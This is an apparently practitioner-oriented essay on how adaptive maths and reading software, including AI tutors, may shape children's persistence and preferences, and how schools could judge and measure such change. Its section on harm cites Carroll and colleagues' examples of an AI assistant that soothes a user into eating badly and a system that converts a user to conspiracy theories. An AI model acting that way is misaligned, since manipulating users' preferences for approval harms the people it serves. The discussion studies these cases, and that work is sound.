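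A reviewer should first find out when the help appears, because the same tutor can have very different effects if it opens by itself. Khan Academy's Khanmigo used to be one click away from each exercise. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Help that children use so rarely can't change their persistence much. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default shortly after the page loads, so earlier results may not predict its effects now. The reviewer should ask how many seconds pass before help appears, whether a wrong answer triggers it, and whether the company shortened the delay because completion went up.

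It also matters whether the child has to attempt the problem before getting help. The reviewer can test this in ten minutes by opening a problem and typing only "What is the answer?" The product might give the answer immediately, ask for an attempt, or give the answer only on the third request. If it asks for an attempt, the reviewer can type "7" to see whether it accepts any attempt. The reviewer should also check whether children can skip a problem without penalty, as with Math Garden's question mark, because they can use this to avoid hard problems without ever opening a hint.

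But a tutor that only asks questions can drive children away. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, cite a case in which half of 885 students turned off a tutor's restrictions when they had the option, and another in which pupils with a question-only tutor went from doing the minimum to refusing to work. Their own design, which they tested on 131 adults learning to program, gives more help after each failure and returns to the lightest help as soon as the learner makes use of it. For Nora, the steps might be:

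1. Ask what has to be true of two fractions before she can add them.
2. Point to the 4 and the 3 in 1/4 + 2/3.
3. Show her 1/4 + 2/4, which she can add directly, and ask what is different.
4. Tell her to use twelfths, and leave the conversion and the addition to her.

If she works it out at the second step, the help for her next difficulty starts again at the first step. Learners found this tutor less frustrating than one that only asked questions. This tutor gave away the full answer in one session in sixteen, while the question-only tutor did so in one session in six, even though the researchers had designed it never to give the answer. A supplier's claim that its tutor doesn't give answers is therefore worth checking against real conversations. Hou and colleagues compared what the tutors required of learners, how much work learners handed over and how frustrated they felt. They did not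 test whether learners persisted longer after the tutor was taken away.

Finally, the reviewer should find out whether the help fades over months as well as within a problem. A product could return to the lightest hint every time, and Nora could still be asking for one on every problem in June. The supplier can use its records to compare the share of problems each child solved without help in the first month and the last, using problems of similar difficulty. If Nora's share hasn't risen, she may be relying on the hints or may simply like having them. An hour with the hint button switched off would help to show which.

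## Predict how short, well-defined tasks could change tolerance for long and open-ended work

Nora might answer thirty items in twenty minutes of fraction practice. When she works on her board game, nobody tells her what to do next, and she can go half an hour without any sign of progress. If most of her schoolwork comes in one-minute tasks, she might find long, open-ended work like the game harder to tolerate.

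In the experiments on AI help, adults skipped more problems after losing their assistant, but each problem took only about a minute, so the results don't settle whether short tasks change tolerance for long, open-ended work. That tolerance involves at least three things. Suppose Nora's teacher gives her forty minutes for the board game. She may start well but get careless after fifteen minutes because she has trouble sustaining effort. She may be able to concentrate all afternoon but stare at a blank sheet because she can't stand not knowing what to do. Or she may cope with both the length and the uncertainty and still choose a fraction quiz whenever one is on offer. Software could improve one of these and harm another, but researchers have mostly studied them one at a time.

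### Twenty minutes without a break

*Cognitive endurance* is the ability to keep up performance during continuous mental effort. The best evidence that practice builds it comes from a trial with 1,636 pupils in six primary schools serving mostly low-income families around Lucknow, in northern India. In *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned each child to one of three activities during study periods, one to three times a week from August to January. Some children solved maths problems on a tablet. Others used a tablet to solve mazes and shape puzzles that contained no numbers or words. The rest had an ordinary study period, in which a teacher wrote about five maths problems on the board and then did her own work. The tablet groups practised for about 20 minutes at a time, for a total of 10 to 20 extra hours.

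The researchers then gave all the children tests in listening, maths and visual reasoning, with the questions in random order. Children from the ordinary study period were about 12% less likely to answer a question correctly in the last fifth of a test than in the first. Tablet practice made no difference at the start of the tests, but in the second half it reduced the fall in performance by about 22%. The effect was almost the same for maths and puzzles. A second calculation, using the whole test, gave a reduction of about 9%.

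School marks rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a child in the middle of a class of thirty up one place. They rose even in Hindi and English, which neither activity taught. Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025) report the same main results in the journal version. Three to five months after the practice ended, the whole-test estimate was still about 9%, but the second-half estimate had shrunk by a quarter and could by then have been due to chance.

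Prizes improved children's scores at the start of a test but did not slow the decline that followed. In one round of tests, the researchers offered some children toys for higher scores. This raised the share of correct answers in the first tenth of the test by 16 percentage points, but performance then fell at least as fast as it did without prizes. If Nora flags halfway through an essay, a bigger reward may only get her to start faster. Children also tended to do worse on a question that followed a hard one, and tablet practice did not change this. The practice seems to have improved their stamina but not their ability to recover from setbacks.

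The maths program showed one short problem at a time and adjusted the difficulty, much as Nora's does. Short tasks therefore don't reduce endurance by themselves. The important feature was probably that each problem followed the last with almost nothing in between. Brown and colleagues chose plain software without animations so that children would have to make themselves concentrate. They warn that an engrossing video game might not work as well.

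A program that celebrates every answer could have a different effect. Suppose each of Nora's items takes 45 seconds and is followed by 15 seconds of falling coins. In twenty minutes she does fifteen minutes of maths, but never more than 45 seconds at a stretch. Short breaks tend to refresh attention, so her last few answers might be better with the coins than without them, and anyone running a product test would then have a reason to keep them. But she would get less practice at carrying on when she is tired. The Indian trial did not compare continuous practice with practice in short, rewarded units, so this is only a guess.

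The result also depends on what the software replaces. In the ordinary study period, children concentrated for between zero and ten minutes, so the tablets gave them more sustained work than they would otherwise have had. If a school instead made room for the software by cutting a 40-minute writing lesson to 20 minutes, Nora would concentrate for just as long in total, but her longest stretch would be half as long. A trial there might find the opposite result with the same program.

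Evidence from Pakistan suggests that the rest of the school day matters too. Brown and colleagues compared children of nearly the same age who had started school a year apart because of a birthday rule. An extra year of school reduced the decline in performance over the course of a test by 31%, but they detected no benefit in the worst schools. The gains were concentrated in schools where pupils spent more class time working on their own.

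### A reward for every word

Brown and colleagues left out the rewards, but older experiments varied how much work a child had to do for each reward. Eisenberger (1992), in *Learned Industriousness*, proposed that people can learn to mind effort less. If hard work regularly leads to a reward, they come to associate the feeling of effort with something good. If easy work earns the reward, they associate ease with it instead, and effort stays unpleasant. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had argued that teaching programs should advance in easy steps to spare pupils the distress of failing. Eisenberger objected that many tasks outside such programs take a lot of persistence, and that pupils who are rewarded every time cope less well when they later fail.

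*Transfer of persistence across behaviors* (Eisenberger, 1979) reports the experiment closest to Nora's coins. Children with learning disabilities earned tokens for reading and spelling words. Some got a token for every correct word, and others got one for every four or five. In a later 50-minute maths test, the children who had to get more words right for each token spent more of the time working and solved more problems. But the experiment had only 11 children. They also earned tokens for the maths, so it can't show how they would have worked without a reward. Because it compared only these two ways of giving tokens, it also can't show whether frequent tokens made children less persistent or infrequent ones made them more so.

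In a later experiment, *Effort Training Increases Generalized Self-Control* (Eisenberger, Mitchell and Masterson, 1985) repeatedly let children choose between copying nonsense words for higher pay and waiting the same length of time for lower pay. Over the next few days, the researchers paid some of the children for demanding counting, memory and matching tasks, paid others the same amount for easy ones, and gave a third group no tasks. Afterwards, the children who had done the demanding tasks chose the copying more often than before, while the other two groups chose it about as often as they had at the start. Rewarded hard work therefore made children more willing to make an effort, but a few days of rewarded easy work did not make them less willing.

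Eisenberger describes experiments in which college students did short puzzles and then wrote an essay. Students wrote longer and better essays if they had solved harder problems, or if they had worked on a mixture of anagrams, maths and visual puzzles rather than the same number of puzzles of one kind. Short tasks with right answers can apparently increase the effort people put into open-ended work, provided the tasks are difficult. But the researchers assigned the essays, so the experiments measured effort and did not show whether the students would have chosen to write.

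A habit of effort may also apply only to work set by the same person. In another experiment, two people took turns giving students a spot-the-difference task. One asked for five differences between each pair of drawings, and the other asked for only one. Students later wrote longer, better essays when the more demanding person assigned them. Nora could similarly learn that tablet work is over quickly without expecting the same of her teacher's projects. A change that appeared only on the tablet would not count as drift.

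### Work without a method

A child who can work for a long time can still get stuck when nobody has shown her how to begin. The best-known research on learning in this situation is about *productive failure*, an approach that the learning scientist Manu Kapur developed. Pupils try to solve a problem before anyone teaches them the method. Most fail, and then the teacher explains the method. For example, before their first lesson on comparing fractions, Nora's class might have to decide who is the better shot, a player who scored 3 baskets from 5 throws or one who scored 5 from 8. A typical practice program instead gives children problems they can probably already solve.

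Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies and found a moderate advantage for having students try a problem before being taught how to solve it. In Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, Sinha explains that instruction first works just as well for learning to carry out a procedure, but trying the problem first helps more when students have to understand why the procedure works or use it on a different kind of problem. These findings are about learning, and don't show whether students who have struggled in this way become more comfortable with the next problem they don't know how to start.

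Two classroom experiments are more relevant because they measured how pupils felt about the uncertainty. In *The Benefits of Uncertain Instruction*, Lamnina (2019) taught 138 American seventh- and eighth-graders how far a spring stretches when pulled. Some watched a video that gave them the formula, then practised with it on paper and in a computer simulation. The others had to invent the formula using the same examples and simulation before seeing the video. Pupils who invented the formula felt less certain, were more curious and did better on new kinds of problem.

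The comparison of curiosity was not quite fair, because the inventors answered the questions about curiosity before they had seen the solution. The others already knew it, so they had less to wonder about. In Lamnina's second experiment, all 208 pupils had to invent a formula. Half first watched a video about what a formula is and what their answer should look like, and the other half watched one about the history of science. The pupils who watched the history video became more curious and again did better on new kinds of problem. Guidance can therefore reduce curiosity even when it doesn't give the answer away, which matters for software that breaks every problem into steps.

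In the first experiment, Lamnina also told some of the inventors to expect to feel uncertain, hoping this would make the feeling less unpleasant. They ended up less curious than the inventors who got no warning.

Lamnina measured curiosity during lessons that lasted two or three days, using problems with a single correct formula. Pupils knew what they were looking for, even if they didn't know how to find it, whereas Nora knows neither with the board game. *Middle School Students' Learning Engagement and Achievement in an Uncertainty-driven Science Classroom*, a longer study of uncertainty in lessons with more than 700 pupils, found gains in achievement but mixed changes in engagement.

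### When an easier task is on offer

Researchers at Brown University gave children aged five to seven a toy machine made of gears and let them choose between easy and hard building instructions at each stage. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (2026), children who had done well on hard instructions were more likely to choose hard ones again, but how well they did on easy ones made no apparent difference to their choices. If the same is true of schoolwork, answering a hundred easy fraction questions correctly may not make a child want a harder one. But the researchers didn't randomly assign children to succeed, and those who did well on the hard instructions may have been keener on a challenge from the start.

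Success may also matter less than this suggests. Chevalier, at the University of Edinburgh, studied how much 73 children aged 7 to 12 valued mental effort. The children who put in more effort valued it more, whether or not they did well.

Teachers can change how often children choose hard tasks. In *Ever Failed, Try Again, Succeed Better*, Alan, Boneva and Ertac tested a program in Turkey in which teachers praised effort and taught children to treat failure as something to learn from. The World Bank's *Building Grit in the Classroom and Measuring Changes in it* describes how they measured the result in almost 3,000 fourth-graders. Children had ninety seconds to search a grid of numbers for three pairs that each added to 100, and before most rounds they could choose an easy or a hard grid. In the ordinary classes, more than 70% of the children who had a choice began with the hard grid, but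 by the fifth round only 27% to 41% still chose it. Children in the program were 9 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose it throughout. Among children who had to start with the hard grid and failed, those in the program were 14 to 18 percentage points more likely to try it again.

Choosing the easy grid was not necessarily a sign of weak character. The hard one paid four prizes and about a quarter of children solved it, so it was worth about one prize on average:

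0.25 × 4 = 1

Children won one prize for solving the easy grid, and almost all of them solved it, so a typical child lost nothing by choosing it. Even young children can be strategic in this way. In *Children Strategically Decide What to Practice*, children aged four to eight practised whichever game, easy or difficult, they knew would be on their test. If Nora's school judges her by quiz scores, she may choose quizzes over her board game for the same reason, and her teacher would learn little about her tastes from that choice.

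The Turkish experiment measured children's willingness to take on hard tasks. Both grids took ninety seconds and had right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the children also became more willing to do long or open-ended work. Alan and colleagues found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations on a maths test two and a half years later, but a maths score doesn't show what kind of work the children were choosing by then.

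Software could also reward children simply for choosing a harder task. A trial registered at UC Davis, with children aged 9 to 13, rewards one group for picking the more challenging version of a mental task.

### Predictions for a particular program

No experiment seems to have followed children from using adaptive software to a later free choice between a short exercise and an open-ended project. Existing studies still support some predictions, some more strongly than others.

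The safest prediction is that a program will improve endurance if it keeps children thinking hard for twenty minutes they would otherwise have wasted. If it replaces long pieces of writing or project work, endurance may fall, but nobody has tested this directly. For a program that gives a coin for every easy item, the prediction should be that children will put less effort into similar exercises that give coins less often. There is little evidence for this, and even less reason to expect the change to spread to projects.

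A program that always teaches the method before setting the problem gives children no practice at starting problems they haven't been shown how to solve. They will probably be less curious during the lesson than if they had tried the problem first. We don't know whether they will also avoid open-ended work later.

Predictions about choice should account for what else a child does at school. Suppose Nora and her classmate Oliver use the same program for the same number of minutes. Nora also finishes a project each term that she is proud of, while Oliver's only successes come from the software. If the result with the toy gears carries over to projects, Oliver is more likely to choose the quiz in June, and a study that recorded only minutes of software use would not show why.

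## Decide which changes would count as harm

Schools are supposed to change what children like. The statutory English curriculum, *National curriculum in England* (2014), aims to develop pupils' "love of literature" and the habit of reading for pleasure. But the National Literacy Trust (2026), a charity, found that 36.1% of children and young people aged 8 to 18 enjoy reading in their free time, down from 58.6% in 2016. The share who read daily fell from 32.0% to 20.3%. If an app reversed that decline, few people would object to it changing what children like.

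A change in a child's preferences is not by itself an objection to the software. Raising children seems to consist largely of shaping their values, yet imposing values on other people is usually suspect. The philosopher Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this tension "the liberal dilemma of childrearing".

Suppose a school already knows that software changed two of its pupils. In September, Nora chose to work on her board game on about half of her free afternoons. By June she nearly always picks two-minute maths puzzles, which she enjoys, and she tries to get out of anything longer than a lesson. Oliver hated reading in September and never read by choice. After a year with a reading app he reads every day, including paper books at his grandmother's house. Similar children who didn't use the software didn't change in these ways. Most people would worry about Nora and be pleased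 for Oliver, but a principle that supports both reactions is hard to find.

### Four tests

The simplest test compares a child's preferences with those she had before using the software, and counts any change as harm. Its advantage is that a company can't pass it by changing what the child prefers, because the standard is her original preferences.

A more forgiving test compares how the child changes while using the software with how she would have changed without it. A school would naturally use its ordinary lessons as this baseline, rather than random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove harm, because their list of "safe" changes is bound to leave out some good ones.

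The endorsement test is whether the child approves of the change, now or once she has grown up. Clayton (2013), in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, defends using the adult's verdict in arguing that parents should not enrol young children in a religion. A small child is too young to reject a religion for considered reasons, but she can do so as an adult. Her parents can't predict what she will believe, and they can raise her well without enrolling her, so they have a strong reason not to commit her to something she may later reject. Clayton does want parents to develop general capacities, such as the ability to choose and pursue goals, because an adult needs these whatever her goals are. By this reasoning, software that strengthens persistence is easier to justify than software that gives a child a taste for one kind of activity.

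A change passes the open-future test if it leaves open the lives the child might choose. The test comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". A small child can't yet use some adult rights, such as the right to choose a religion, so other people must protect them until she can. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby's right to walk down the pavement. The baby can't walk yet, but cutting off his legs would violate that right in advance. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), an essay on Feinberg's argument, explains that he imagines a trustee protecting the child's rights partly against the child herself. A change could therefore fail the test even if she is happy with it.

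### Nora's puzzles

Nora has moved away from her initial preferences and from what similar children came to like, so the software fails both comparisons. It seems to pass the endorsement test, because she enjoys the puzzles. But enjoying puzzles is different from being glad that she enjoys them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that designers need to know what people think of their own preferences. They call these attitudes *meta-preferences*, and their example of a guilty pleasure is a film that somebody enjoys but wishes she didn't. Nora could be in any of these positions:

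| | She is content with this | She wishes it were otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| She likes puzzles | "I'm a puzzle person" | "I wish I didn't pick them every time" |
| She dislikes projects | "Projects are a waste of time" | "I wish I liked making things" |

The software's log would look the same however a child felt about the change in her preferences, so somebody has to ask her. If she wishes she liked making things, the software has changed her in a way she doesn't want, even though she enjoys using it.

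Nobody can yet ask Nora what she will think as an adult. In *Taking Precautions When Shaping a Child's Values*, Altman (2019) treats shaping a child's values as a decision about risk. Parents should consider the futures their child could plausibly have and judge each one from the point of view of the adult living it. In one of Altman's examples, a talented pianist drops maths and science during high school to practise, then discovers at college that she wants a scientific career. Altman thinks her parents probably took a reasonable risk, because she is only a few years behind and still has their support. By contrast, parents whose threats leave a daughter with lasting emotional scars took an unreasonable risk. On this view, parents must take reasonable steps to prevent their child from having serious difficulty living by the values she ends up with, but they don't have to make every path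 equally easy.

Whether the change harms Nora depends largely on whether it can be reversed. She will probably need to be able to do long pieces of work as an adult, as most people do. If a good teacher could get her back into projects in a few weeks, her taste for puzzles limits her very little. But if she reaches sixteen without ever having finished anything that took more than an hour, she will struggle with many of the courses and jobs she might want. It also matters whether she avoids projects only in her free time or abandons the ones her teacher sets.

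The school might require one project a term as a precaution, but compulsion could make her like projects even less. Altman discusses a similar problem with ski helmets, which may make teenage boys more reckless. Suppose a helmet raises a boy's risk of an accident from 0.3% to 0.4%, but cuts the share of accidents that cause a serious head injury from 20% to 5%. His risk of such an injury still falls:

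without a helmet: 0.003 × 0.20 = 6 in 10,000

with a helmet: 0.004 × 0.05 = 2 in 10,000

Similarly, a compulsory project could be worthwhile even if Nora grumbles more about projects afterwards, as long as she learns how to finish one.

### Oliver's books

Oliver's preferences have changed even more than Nora's, and similar children still don't read. A school that strictly compared him with either his earlier self or those children would have to count his reading as harm. The open-future test favours the change, because a boy who reads well can do more later and has lost little, unless the books have replaced his friends.

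Oliver's endorsement might even be a reason not to leave his preferences as they are. Ashton and Franklin think it would be bad for a recommender to stop people from changing in ways they want to. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. If Oliver said in September that he wished he liked reading, an app that adapted only to his dislike would have served him badly.

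The tests therefore give different results. Both changes count as harm under both comparisons, but neither would if we judged by the child's present enjoyment. The open-future test comes closest to the common reaction, but whether it counts Nora's change as harm depends on facts that nobody will have for years.

A school could accept only changes that pass every test. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a strict rule of this kind and seven other standards for AI systems that can change what people want. Under the strict rule, a system may act only if every version of the person, before and after any influence, would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. In many situations, this means the system may not act at all. The Oliver who hated reading would veto the app if he had no wish to change. Each of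 the other seven standards sometimes allows a result that at least one version of the person would consider worse than having no system.

One of their examples shows why arithmetic can't settle the matter. An AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system scores every exposure by Bob's opinion at the time, the total after three is

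−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

and converting him looks worthwhile. But the same numbers could describe Oliver, who was miserable in his first reading session and delighted in later ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that with a different story, the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Somebody has to judge that reading is good for a child and that conspiracy theories are bad for Bob. *Beyond an Open Future* (2017), an article about enhancing children's mental abilities, likewise argues that an open future covers only some of the risks to a child's welfare, and that people also have to assess the ends they are pursuing.

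### Objections and replies

A child's initial preferences may be poor ones. Perhaps Oliver hated reading because he had spent two years with books that were too hard for him. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the start and keeps acting on them. If the user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. A school can still give weight to initial preferences by requiring anyone who wants to change them to give a reason. Oliver's trouble following his books is a good reason to change how he feels about reading, but the fact that children finish more puzzles than projects doesn't justify changing how Nora feels about projects.

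The baseline has a different problem, which is that no upbringing is neutral. Olivia Newman argues from research in psychology that nobody chooses a way of life independently of their social surroundings. A school without the software still shapes children's tastes through its worksheets, its library and its teachers' enthusiasms. If its ordinary lessons put children off reading, an app that leaves them just as bored causes no drift from the baseline but does them no good.

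Some influences are still more acceptable than others. Millum observes that it would generally be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent to remove his desire for whisky, but fine to put him off it by explaining the evidence on alcohol and cancer, even though the result is the same. Similarly, it is better for Oliver to read because the app found him funny books than because he is afraid of losing a streak, even if he reads for just as long. It also matters whether anybody can answer for the influence. A teacher who promotes reading does so openly, and parents can argue with her about it. If Nora's taste for puzzles is a side effect of a completion target, there may be nobody who chose it and can defend it.

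One objection to relying on endorsement is that the software may have produced it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up eating badly but feeling content. If only her final opinion counts, the assistant did well. Asking about meta-preferences, meaning which preferences a person wants to have, doesn't fully solve this. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could target those too.

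A child's approval of a change can still count for something even if the software influenced it, because all education influences what people approve of. Adults who love books, for example, tend to approve of the teachers who made them readers. A school can ask children what they would like to enjoy or be better at before they start using the software, when it can't have influenced their answers. It can ask again later, once they have spent a few weeks without the software. It should also give more weight to regret than to approval. If a child has used the software for a year and still wishes she hadn't changed, the software's influence is unlikely to explain her regret.

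Millum's objections to the open-future test are the most serious. Nobody can maximize a child's options. A mother who takes a job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons, closes off some of his options but doesn't violate his rights. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but people then need other arguments to decide what is reasonable, and the right adds nothing to those arguments. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) goes further and argues that children have no distinctive right to an open future, and that any valid claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights.

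Millum also points out that Feinberg's right, which derives from the rights of adults, doesn't cover preferences. Adults have no right that other people leave their tastes alone, so shaping a child's tastes can't violate such a right in advance. Nora is still free to do projects but doesn't want to. The best reply is that a ten-year-old's tastes affect what she will be able to do later. If she avoids projects for years, she won't learn to plan one. A school can make this argument from Nora's interests without mentioning rights, but it still has to ask which abilities she would lack and how hard it would be to acquire them later.

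### Write the list before anyone sees the data

Because the tests disagree, anyone who has already seen the results can pick a test that supports the verdict they want. A developer can say that Nora loves her puzzles, and a critic can say that the app overrode Oliver's wishes. Before any data come in, parents, teachers and the developer should write down which changes they want and which they don't, with a reason for each. They should also ask the children which changes they would want.

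The entries on the list have to be specific, because people who seem to agree often want different things. Tes' *Why schools should stop pushing reading for pleasure* (2026) quotes Estelle Bellamy, director of English at a group of schools in England, who wants pupils to know how important reading is, whether or not they like it. Teresa Cremin of the Open University wants them to choose to read habitually, out of their own interests. An app could achieve either aim without the other, so "loves reading" is too vague an entry, and "picks up a book when there are other things to do" is much better.

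Each entry also needs to say how large the change must be before the school acts, and what the school will do. A list for Nora and Oliver's school might look like this, with invented figures. Except in the last row, each change is measured against similar classes without the software.

| Change by June | Verdict | What the school will do |
|---|---|---|
| Children read more often in a free half-hour | Wanted | If the rise is under 5 percentage points, reconsider the app |
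| Children choose puzzles more often in free time but still choose projects as often | Acceptable | Nothing |
| Children choose projects less often when both are on offer | Unwanted | If the fall is 10 points or more, have the developer change the mix of tasks |
| More children abandon projects that a teacher has set | Unwanted | If the rise is 5 points or more, suspend the software and bring back supported projects |
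| Children say they wish the software had not changed what they like | Unwanted | If one child in ten says so, find out why before renewing |

Altman's reasoning suggests setting lower limits for changes that would do more damage or be harder to reverse, which is why the limit here is lower for abandoned projects than for a change in free choice. The group should also decide how to respond to changes in individual children, because a class average can hide large ones. For example, a teacher could talk to any child who has avoided every project for a term.

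The group won't agree on everything. One family may want more maths and less fiction, and the developer may see nothing wrong with children coming to prefer short tasks. The strict rule that would have denied Oliver his app is more useful for these disagreements. If any of the three parties objects to a change, the developer shouldn't deliberately tune the software to produce it, and the list should record the dispute.

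Everyone should keep a dated copy of the list. Some changes will still be a surprise because, as Newman also argues, people can't predict how different experiences will affect preferences. If an unlisted change is plainly bad, the school should still act on it, but record that it judged the change after seeing the results. It can then add the change to the list for next year's pupils.

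## Choose measures that would show the change

A school should take its main measure of the changes it wants and fears outside the software, with no coins or prizes on offer, using a task that the software did not train. In Nora's fraction game, the algorithm keeps adjusting the difficulty, so a child who tries for longer may only have received easier items. If coins are still available, a child may choose fractions just to earn them. A persistence test that used fractions would partly measure how well children had learned fractions.

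Tests of the undermining effect are an exception, because they measure whether a child still chooses the activity that used to earn coins. For these tests, researchers can offer fraction work on paper, on a topic that neither group has practised.

A measure should also be reliable, meaning that a child would get a similar score if she took it again, and valid, meaning that the score reflects what it is meant to measure. Studies often report reliability as *Cronbach's alpha*, which shows how closely the parts of a measure agree. Researchers usually consider values above 0.7 good.

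### Free time

The 1973 drawing experiment measured the share of free play that each child spent with the felt-tip pens. A school could put out books, building bricks and paper number puzzles, tell the children to do whatever they like, and have an observer note once a minute what each child is doing. If Nora is doing the puzzles in 6 of 15 notes, her score is 40%.

This measure records what a child does, which can differ from what she says. *Effects of Praise and “Easy” Feedback* describes an experiment by Haimovitz and Henderlong Corpus (2011) in which college students reported more intrinsic motivation after praise for how they had worked than after praise for their personal qualities, but were no more likely to take extra puzzles home.

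Other things can affect the score too. Nora may go to the bricks because Oliver is there, or to the puzzles because an adult is watching and puzzles look like work. The observer should therefore seem busy with something else, and the materials should be equally new to every child.

Psychologists have used free-choice time for half a century, but studies of its reliability are hard to find. A school can check for itself by observing the same children on two afternoons. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.4, so one afternoon is a poor guide to the next. Averaging four afternoons would give a reliability of

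(4 × 0.4) / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73

Four short observations are therefore much more useful than one if the school wants to know about individual children. One afternoon may be enough to compare large groups.

### Giving up, trying again and choosing hard problems

A school could copy the skip button that Liu and colleagues used with adults, and measure the share of problems each child skips. Children must know that they won't lose marks for wrong answers, or skipping could be a sensible way to protect their marks.

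With only three final problems, though, a person's skip rate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the control group skipped 7% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which suggests that most people skipped nothing and a few skipped a lot. A school would learn more from eight or ten problems, hard enough that a typical child is tempted to skip some. It should also give everybody a few problems before the software arrives, to see who already skips them.

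Researchers often study how children respond to failure by making sure that every child fails. For *A Growth Mindset Scale for Young Children (GM-C)*, a researcher asked young children to find the rotated version of an object among three pictures. None of the pictures matched in any of the four test rounds, and after two of the rounds the researcher said "Try again!" The child could then do something else (scored 0), play a few more rounds (0.5) or play "a whole bunch more" (1). Because no child could succeed, differences in skill can't directly affect the score. But a child might keep playing to please the researcher or to stay out of class.

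Time spent on a task is another possible score. *The Belief Behavior Link* measured how long 143 Chinese children aged 4 to 9 spent trying to open a difficult puzzle box. Time gives a finer scale than three answers, but a child who fiddles absent-mindedly with the box gets the same score as one who tests ideas for the same amount of time.

Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, Let Me Do It for You*, used several such measures in three experiments with 619 Dutch children aged 7 to 9. In the first, children did six puzzles on a laptop, and the computer told all of them that they had solved three, however they did. A researcher then supposedly decided whether each child needed the answer to the seventh puzzle, a hint or no help. Afterwards the children could choose whether to do another puzzle. The later experiments also measured how many hard puzzles children chose and how many seconds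 they spent on an unsolvable one.

Across the experiments, children who received help felt less competent and liked the task less, and in the third experiment they also sought fewer challenges. The effects were modest, and giving hints was little better than giving answers. The children had not asked for help, so the results are most relevant to software that shows hints automatically. They also show that these measures can detect the effect of a small change in how adults treat primary pupils.

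As with the Turkish number grids, prizes can distort a choice between easy and hard problems. In Innovations for Poverty Action's *SES Triangle Task* (2025), players have 60 seconds to count the triangles in a figure, and earn 5 points for an easy figure or 10 for a difficult one. Suppose Nora solves 90% of easy figures and 40% of difficult ones. Her average winnings per round are

easy: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

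difficult: 0.4 × 10 = 4

If a term of shape puzzles raises her success rate on difficult figures to 50%, each one becomes worth an average of 5 points to her. That gives her a reason to switch to them, even if she likes a challenge no more than before. A school should therefore leave out the points and ask which kind of figure she wants next.

The PERC task measures persistence, effort, resilience and challenge-seeking in one computer test. Porter, Catalán Molina and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Mastery Behaviors at Scale*, report that scores agreed with what pupils said about their own behaviour and helped to predict their grades. They validated the task on 3,188 adolescents, so a primary school would first have to try it on younger children to check that they understand the instructions and that their scores are reliable.

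No single task covers persistence. In *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans*, Määttänen, Makkonen and colleagues (2021) gave 54 people six unpleasant or frustrating tasks, including impossible anagrams, a boring video and holding a hand in very cold water. The results formed two groups. The grouping is uncertain with so few people, but a school shouldn't assume that a child who gives up on a puzzle would also give up on a long, dull job.

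### Dull sums next to a video

The Academic Diligence Task tests whether pupils keep at boring work when something more enjoyable is available. For three blocks of three minutes, they can do single-digit subtractions or switch to videos or, in some versions, Tetris. Researchers measure the number of subtractions solved or the share of time spent on them. According to *The neurocognitive correlates of academic diligence in adolescent girls*, the subtractions are meant to be so easy that the score depends on diligence rather than skill, and that even pupils who like maths get bored.

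That reasoning is weaker for younger children. In one sample of American pupils about to leave high school, the typical pupil got 98% of the sums right. A ten-year-old who has practised on maths software may still get noticeably faster at subtraction and so solve more sums without becoming more diligent. Scoring the time spent on sums instead would avoid this problem, but time was the least reliable score in the largest comparison of measures.

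That comparison comes from *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues, 2022), which used 3,997 sets of results collected from French pupils aged 13 on average. Alpha was 0.58 for sums solved and 0.44 for time, and scores from one year to the next correlated at 0.51 and 0.41 respectively. *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) reported a higher alpha of 0.78 for sums solved among the American pupils.

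Low reliability makes a real effect look smaller:

observed d = true d × √reliability

If a measure has a reliability of 0.58, a true effect of 0.25 would appear as 0.19. A study would need about 1.7 times as many children to have the same chance of detecting the effect as it would with a perfectly reliable measure.

Evidence for the task's validity is also mixed. According to *Validation of survey effort measures of grit and self-control*, scores in an earlier study of more than 900 high-school pupils correlated at only 0.09 to 0.17 with pupils' ratings of their own conscientiousness, self-control and grit. The scores did, however, predict grades, graduation and college enrolment. In the French study, scores correlated at 0.15 with a record of good behaviour based on lateness, absences and punishments.

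The wording and the distraction can also affect the score. Before the task in *More Effort, Less Fatigue*, pupils read a story about the benefits of doing subtractions. A child who believes what adults tell her may therefore do more sums than an equally diligent child who doubts them. Researchers replaced the games and videos with photographs of people or landscapes in *The effect of social preference on academic diligence in adolescence* to see whether the kind of temptation matters. If Nora's software has made her tired of screen games, Tetris will tempt her less and she will look more diligent.

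A school that uses maths software could replace the sums with a dull task that nobody has practised, such as crossing out every star on a page of symbols. The school would then have to test for itself whether the new version is reliable.

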